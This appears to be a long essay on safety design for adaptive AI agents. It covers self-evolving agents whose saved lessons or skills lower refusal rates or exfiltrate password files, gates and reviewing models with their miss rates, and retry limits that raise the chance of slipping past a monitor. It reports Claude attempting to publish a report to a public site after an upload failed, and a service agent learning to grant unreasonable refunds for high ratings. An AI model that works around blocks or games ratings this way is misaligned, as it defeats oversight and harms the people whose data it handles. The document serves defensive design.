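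Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience alone can make agents less safe. Their agents did ordinary web or household tasks and saved lessons from them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured the share they carried out, which rose for all seven models on every benchmark. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra general instructions of the same length to test whether a longer prompt alone caused the effect.

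| Model | Harmful browser tasks carried out: no saved lessons | With saved lessons | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The comparison is good evidence that the content of the lessons caused the rise. The lessons described how to get things done and contained almost nothing about when to decline. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe, although each lesson was harmless.

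Part of the increase reflects greater competence more than a loss of caution. Zhao and colleagues found that 18% to 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe on the household benchmark, depending on the model, happened because the lessons helped the agent format its output correctly. The agent had previously failed at these harmful tasks by accident. When memory also included refusals of harmful tasks, the agents became safer but began to refuse harmless requests too.

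Similar declines occur when agents change other parts of themselves. In Shao, Ren and colleagues' *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of software repair to its memory. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the rate to only 66.9%.

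Tools that agents wrote for themselves caused a different problem. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The second task in each pair was security-sensitive, and on average the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of these, either because the tool they had made for the first task had a flaw or because they used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate example, an agent made a tool that removed personal details such as names and telephone numbers from customer records. The tool worked properly on those records, but when the agent later used it on medical records, it left in the patients' ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify someone.

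Saved skills can carry harm from one task to another more directly. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to set up a program that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent again sends out a file that may contain passwords.

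Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent software and learning method, all with the same underlying model. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm during harmless tasks in a new session. Usefulness on harmless tasks also rose in 15 combinations, so a developer who tracked only usefulness would probably have kept many of the unsafe ones. The harm came through the saved skills, since nothing else carried over between sessions. But half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, so the study tested what can happen under attack and didn't measure how often it happens in an ordinary office.

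Rasmussen's model fits some of this evidence better than the rest. Shao and colleagues had language models train themselves on coding problems the models had created, and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, as Rasmussen's model would suggest. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, safety declined mostly early on, then levelled off without recovering.

Shao and colleagues gave a simulated customer-service agent ten test requests after every ten rounds of work. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and from this one case it had learned to connect refunds with good ratings.

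Sudden change makes an agent's behaviour harder to bound than gradual change does. A manager watching the service agent for a slow trend would have found none, and a tester who stopped at round 50 would have called it stable. The 3/*n* bound from harmless runs has the same weakness, because it applies only to an agent with the memory, skills and harness it had during those runs. An agent that has since learned from one generous refund needs a new test.

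## How can an agent be left free to adapt within firm limits?

If nobody can test every route an agent might take, designers can leave the route to the agent and set fixed conditions for actions with serious consequences, as Ma and colleagues do with their check on uploads.

Both sides of the argument about Safety-II could probably accept such a design. It draws boundaries in advance around the losses that stakeholders care about, as Leveson wants, and leaves the room for adjustment that Hollnagel wants, because a condition on the upload constrains ordinary work much less than a procedure that prescribes each step. The harder questions are what is lost by imposing such limits and what should happen when an agent runs into one.

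### What a gate can guarantee

A gate is software that accepts or refuses each action before it takes effect. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when a gate's guarantee holds whatever model sits behind it. In their scheme, the gate draws up the set of acceptable actions before each step, without using anything the agent has proposed. Let *α*ₜ be the largest chance that the set at step *t* contains an action it shouldn't, and let *η* be the chance that the engineers' own safety argument fails. Then, for a run of *T* steps,

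P(violation) ≤ *α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + *α*ₜ₌*T* + *η*

With forty steps, 0.0005 for each step and 0.005 for *η*, the limit on violations is 2.5%. It stays the same even if the company replaces the model with a hostile one halfway through the run. A worse model finishes fewer tasks and triggers the fallback more often. The fixed limit is useful to a company that changes models more often than it can repeat a safety review.

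The guarantee fails if the agent can produce the same effect another way. For example, an agent can bypass a guarded upload tool if it also has a command line with open internet access.

It also depends on what the gate can observe. Suppose the scanner returns "0 items found" both for a clean file and for a file it could not open. A second result from Wan and colleagues covers such cases, in which two situations call for different decisions:

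*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

Here *α* is the chance of accepting an action the gate should refuse, and *β* is the chance of failing to accept one it should allow. *δ* measures how far the gate's evidence differs between the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the evidence is identical, a gate that wrongly accepts 5% of bad uploads must fail to accept at least 95% of good ones. A better decision rule can't lower this limit, but better evidence can. For example, if the scanner also reports how many pages it read, the gate's evidence for the two files will differ.

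### Limits on attempts

Some gates rely on judgement, for example when a second language model reviews each proposed action. As the formula in *Bounded Loops* showed, each retry gives such a gate another chance to make a mistake. Wan and colleagues add that the size of this effect depends on how the mistakes are related. If the gate wrongly accepts 5% of bad proposals, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 40% when its mistakes are independent. The chance could be as low as 5%, if the gate repeats the same decision every time, or as high as 50%. A fixed rule, such as requiring that an accepted scanner has passed version 7 of the file, avoids the problem because it gives the same answer on the tenth request as on the first.

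Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and can block them. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

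In Anthropic's tests, the gate blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Given these error rates, allowing a small number of retries is a reasonable compromise. If every mistaken block ended the run, and mistakes were independent, the gate would wrongly end 55% of runs with 200 actions. With retries, a mistaken block usually wastes one attempt. But if the gate's misses were independent, at least one of three attempts at something dangerous would get past it 43% of the time, compared with 17% for a single attempt. The real figure is probably lower, since the attempts would resemble one another.

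Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested a fixed limit on retries in *OSGuard*, using agents that operate a desktop computer. They took 40 tasks that the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already do and made 45 riskier versions by changing only the surroundings. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history that should be kept. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reviewed each action before it took effect. If the reviewer blocked an action, it explained why, and the agent could try twice more from the same point before the run ended.

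| | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Ended at the retry limit | – | 4.4% |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped one that had previously succeeded. So few outcomes changed that the experiment gives little evidence on whether two retries is the right number. The main weakness was in recognising danger, and a retry limit can't help much when the guardrail doesn't flag the action. Gemini judged 79.9% of 324 test actions correctly, but on the 58 actions taken from these riskier tasks, no guardrail did better than 57%.

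Any single limit is also crude. In the retry model, stopping early helps most on faults the agent cannot clear, so a budget should depend on what the agent has learned about the fault.

### Reversible actions and checkpoints

A mistake usually does little harm if someone can undo it, so a designer can let an agent take reversible actions freely and save the checks for the rest. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check by the reviewing model, because a developer can inspect and reverse the edits through version control, which stores earlier versions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an added safeguard for commands that could discard unsaved work. The reviewing model receives the current state of the files before such a command runs, so it can tell what would be lost.

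A checkpoint is a saved state that the harness can return to. It lets an agent try an uncertain repair and abandon it, and it lets a person who takes over start from a clean state. Checkpoints take storage and time, and they can restore only what the harness controls. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of thirty experts, gives the example of an agent that books a restaurant. The agent sends the user's address to one provider, the booking fails, and it tries another. It can cancel the booking, but the first provider still has the address.

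So designers have to classify actions by their effects outside the system as well as inside it. An agent should be able to convert and redact copies of the report freely, but each upload needs a check. The harness should also keep its log outside the checkpoint. Otherwise, restoring a saved state would erase the record of what failed, and the agent might try the same thing again.

### A simple fallback

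Long before language-model agents existed, control engineers had a way to use software they could not verify, called the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that engineers cannot prove correct and a slow one that they can. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, change or delete anything. A simple check confirms that the result is in order, and if the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct no matter what does the fast sorting, and Sha notes that a person could even do it.

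It may be impossible to tell whether a particular aircraft command is the right one, so Simplex checks the state that the command would lead to and rejects the command if it might make the aircraft unstable. In Sha's practical example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated new control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

For an agent, the fallback can be a short script, with no model, that keeps the report in a holding folder and notifies a person. It doesn't have to deliver the report. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about Simplex, where the safe controller only has to keep the system safe. The gate should also refuse actions that would disable the fallback, such as deleting the original report, which would leave the script with nothing to hold.

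These guarantees don't transfer easily to language-model agents. Engineers can calculate how an aircraft will respond to a command, but they have no equation to predict the effects of an e-mail. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice to industrial plants, also separates a capable model from an independent check, but it does not claim the formal guarantees of a verified system. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting such methods to agents as an open question, because agents fail more through faulty reasoning and breaches of protocol than through broken hardware. The fallback also reduces performance, and "hold and notify" is safe only when the work can wait.

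### Refusals that list what is missing

A bare refusal leaves the agent to guess what to do next. *HALO* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that returns a list of what needs to change. It is meant for agents that return several outputs at once, such as a drone agent that produces a notice for the operator, a sensor report, a flight action, and a status message that depends on the flight. If the map changes before the drone moves, HALO blocks the flight and the status message but lets the notice and the sensor report through.

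HALO checks each action when the agent proposes it and again immediately before it takes effect. If it blocks an action that could be corrected, it creates what Park and colleagues call a localized obligation. This records why the action failed, what evidence needs refreshing, and which part of the response a new action may replace. The obligation does not authorise any action. The blocked action stays invalid, but the agent, a planner or a rule can propose a replacement, which must pass every check with fresh evidence and a new single-use authorisation.

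Park and colleagues replayed recorded responses while changing the conditions, and compared HALO with versions that lacked one of its parts.

| Version | Valid outputs kept | Actions let through on outdated map data | Outputs let through without their prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision for the whole response | 0 of 248 | 0 of 72 | 0 of 70 |
| Each output checked separately | 248 of 248 | 0 of 72 | 70 of 70 |
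| No second check | 248 of 248 | 72 of 72 | 0 of 70 |
| Full HALO | 248 of 248 | 0 of 72 | 0 of 70 |

HALO showed the same main behaviour on a small physical drone. In all ten runs, it withheld the outdated forward movement, still sent the range report, and accepted a new action to back up and land. In simulated software merges, it also blocked every merge based on outdated approvals or tests.

As with Ma and colleagues' check, the perfect scores show that the software meets its design but don't measure how often it would fail in use. An existing rule system with the same rules made the same first decision, so HALO's contribution is the second check and the controlled recovery. The tests also show that a replacement must get new permission, but this doesn't establish whether a model finds a replacement more easily when it knows what is missing. Ma and colleagues' enforcement experiment gives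 better evidence on that question, with guidance helping the weaker models most.

HALO takes its evidence about the world from trusted sources, never from the agent, which makes it harder for the agent to learn from refusals how to satisfy the check without solving the problem. Claude Code's reviewing model similarly receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad action.

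### Woods's proposals for joint work

These designs mostly concern one agent and its gate. In his 2025 talk, Woods was more interested in how several people and software agents work together when something goes wrong. One of the five lines of work he proposed was to study how automation helped or hindered in past incidents, as Rayo and colleagues did.

| Proposal | What it could mean for agents | What Woods reports so far |
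|---|---|---|
| Managing the configuration as conditions change | Someone can see which agent has which authority, and can withdraw one agent's upload rights or give its queue to another | High demand on people, minimal support |
| "What's Next" diagrams | A display of what each agent will do next, alongside other events in progress | Custom examples, but no tools that scale |
| Acting before saturation | Agents ask for help, and neighbours offer it, while there is still room to respond | Demonstrations in flight-deck automation and in networks of critical digital services |
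| Testing coordination under disruption | Testers interrupt work in progress and observe whether people and agents coordinate and then resume | Modelling methods and design heuristics |

Acting before saturation is the only approach with demonstrations at more than one scale, and none of those Woods lists involve language-model agents. It may be difficult to apply to them, because capacity is easier to measure in an aircraft's controls than in most other systems.

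The case for the first proposal comes from Rayo and colleagues' finding that crews dealt with misbehaving automation largely by reconfiguring it, for example by switching some of it off. While doing so, they sometimes couldn't see changes in the configuration, and a company with five agents and a reviewing model could easily have the same problem. Rayo and colleagues also warn that people need new kinds of information when they monitor automation that monitors other automation.

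"What's Next" diagrams are harder to build for language-model agents than for an autopilot, because a model doesn't generate its next action until it gets there. But the harness can still show what the agent *may* do. For the report, it might show "second scanner not yet tried, one retry left, next attempt at 14:15, upload blocked until a scan passes". A person could use this without predicting what the model will choose.

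### Where should the spare capacity sit?

An agent can be given spare capacity as extra steps, context and permissions. This is cheap and helps with problems nobody expected, but extra permissions add risk. Spare capacity in the harness, the software around the model, might be a second approved scanner or a fallback script. It is more predictable but covers only foreseen problems. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) likewise assigns budgets, escalation rules and safe modes to this software. People are the most expensive source of spare capacity, but only they can decide that a condition is wrong or take responsibility for an exception.

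People who approve an agent's commands one by one soon become less attentive. In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do this and replaced one command in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the reviewing model blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of requests to run commands but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

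Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code. They may also have rejected plans more out of taste than vigilance. Still, the results suggest that asking people to approve every command wastes their capacity, and that a company should instead give them a few decisions that matter and enough time to make them.

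People also have to be able to act. Jenkins and colleagues say effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures for what happens next. A night-shift clerk who receives a message about the scanner but has no access to the security team's system may have none of these.

The number of requests matters too. In the earlier example of 50,000 runs a day, a scanner that is down in 2% of them would produce 1,000 requests. At ten minutes each, these would take 167 hours, a day's work for about 21 people. The harness should therefore combine them into one request about the broken scanner, with a list of the waiting reports.

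### Handing over early and in parts

A late handover uses up the capacity it is supposed to call on. Suppose a report is due at time *D*. A person who receives the problem at time *t* needs *u* minutes to understand it and *r* minutes to fix it, so the handover is in time only if

*D* − *t* ≥ *u* + *r*

The time a person needs to understand the problem grows with each change the agent makes. Suppose it takes ten minutes plus two for each change, and the repair then takes an hour. To meet a 5 p.m. deadline, an agent that has made five changes must hand over by 3:40 p.m., and one that has made 25 must hand over by 3:00 p.m. Each further attempt therefore uses up time and also makes the handover due earlier. These figures are invented, but a company could measure its own in a drill.

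A handover can also happen in stages. At the first sign of a lasting fault, the harness can send a notice that requires no action. If the fault continues, the agent can hand over only the blocked part, here the scan, and keep checking the authorisation and preparing the cover letter. The person then joins while the problem is still small and with some idea of what has happened, unlike in the bumpy, large and late transfers that Rayo and colleagues describe.

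### A complete design for the report upload

Anthropic describes a real event much like this report's running example. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewing model refused and asked the user what to do. The following design is an illustration, and its numbers would need testing.

Only the harness holds credentials that can send files out of the company. Just before each upload, it checks the authorisation register and the scanner's records to confirm that the authorisation is valid, the current version has been scanned, and the scanner read every page. Ma and colleagues used the first two conditions. Each permission covers one upload, so a retry can't send the report twice.

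*Permitted alternatives.* The agent may wait, use the second approved scanner, convert a copy to another format and scan that, or ask the security team to check the report by hand. It may also try unlisted actions that have no outside effect, such as looking up the scanner's status page. It may write a script to search for card numbers and attach the findings to a request for help, but the script does not count as a scan.

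Under the stopping rule, the agent may retry three times after a timeout, waiting one, five and fifteen minutes. If the scanner rejects the company's credentials, the agent goes straight to the second scanner. The agent hands over when both scanners have failed, when the gate has refused three proposals in a row, or when the time left approaches *u* + *r*. If the model stops responding, the fallback script holds the report and opens the request itself.

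*Handoff note.* The request goes to a named person on the security team, and to a second person if nobody accepts it within fifteen minutes. It might read:

> Version 7 of the quarterly report has not gone out and is due at 5 p.m. Scanner A has rejected our credentials since 1:42 p.m. Scanner B cannot open the file. The data owner's authorisation is valid until Friday. I converted one copy to PDF and left the original unchanged. Could you renew the account or check the report by hand by 3:40 p.m.? I will try Scanner A every fifteen minutes and upload only if a scan passes.

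The note covers the agent's own progress, which tickets in ImpasseBench often described incompletely. The harness should fill in the times, file versions and failed calls from its log, so that those parts don't depend on the agent's account.

Testers inject faults at different points in the agent's run. The temporary and lasting versions of each fault should begin with the same error message, or the agent could pass the test by recognising the wording.

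| Injected fault | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| Scanner times out twice, then works | Scanned upload, no request for help |
| Scanner times out for the rest of the day | Second scanner used, report scanned and uploaded |
| Both scanners fail for good | No upload, one request before the cut-off |
| Scanner returns "0 items found" for a file it could not open | Upload refused because the page count doesn't match |
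| Someone edits the report after the scan | New scan before the upload |
| The data owner withdraws the authorisation after the scan | No upload |
| The model becomes unavailable | Fallback script holds the report and opens a request |
| One outage blocks 200 reports | One request that lists them all |
| Nobody answers the request | Second person notified, report still held |

If 300 independent runs of one fault produced no unscanned uploads, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the rate of unscanned uploads for that fault at about 1%. Testers should also count needless requests for help, because an agent that always stops would never upload an unscanned report. The last two rows test the people as well, so real staff should take part in some of the runs. Reading a sample of ordinary successful runs each week would show whether the agent has begun to depend on the second scanner,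 or has found a good route that the company could approve for everyone.

### Objections

Firm limits will sometimes block useful improvisation, as a defender of Safety-II might point out. If the report contains only a public price list, holding it back for a scan protects nobody. *OSGuard*'s guardrail also stopped a run that would have ended safely. The company can let a named person waive the condition for one report and record the reason. If people grant many waivers for price lists, the condition is probably wrong and the company should change it.

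People may also turn off limits that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. People were adjusting their work to save effort, as Hollnagel and Rasmussen would both expect, and the checks gave no protection in those sessions. Making checks stricter can therefore make the whole system less safe if it leads people to turn them off.

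The second objection is that nobody can write down all the conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the possible failures of agents are open-ended and that designers can't list them in advance. Conditions on effects reduce this problem, because a report can leave a company in far fewer ways than an agent can go wrong, but they don't remove it. Wan and colleagues' guarantee starts from a definition of acceptable actions that somebody else must supply, and HALO relies on a trusted catalogue and can't detect undeclared dependencies.

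Designers must then choose how to treat actions that nobody thought of. A gate that allows only listed effects will block many harmless ones, while a gate that blocks only listed dangers will miss the rest. When the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's reviewing model with synthetic cases, the model missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Blocking by default seems the better choice for uploads outside the company, where mistakes are permanent. For edits to a working copy, it would probably do more harm than it prevented.

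The most serious objection is that people may lack the capacity to take over. Managers may have cut the security team because the agent copes so well, or its members may have forgotten how to check a report by hand. No gate or handoff note can replace people who can do the work. The company can run drills, measure how many requests the team can handle in an hour, and have the harness start fewer runs when that number falls. It can also limit agents to work that can safely wait when nobody is free.
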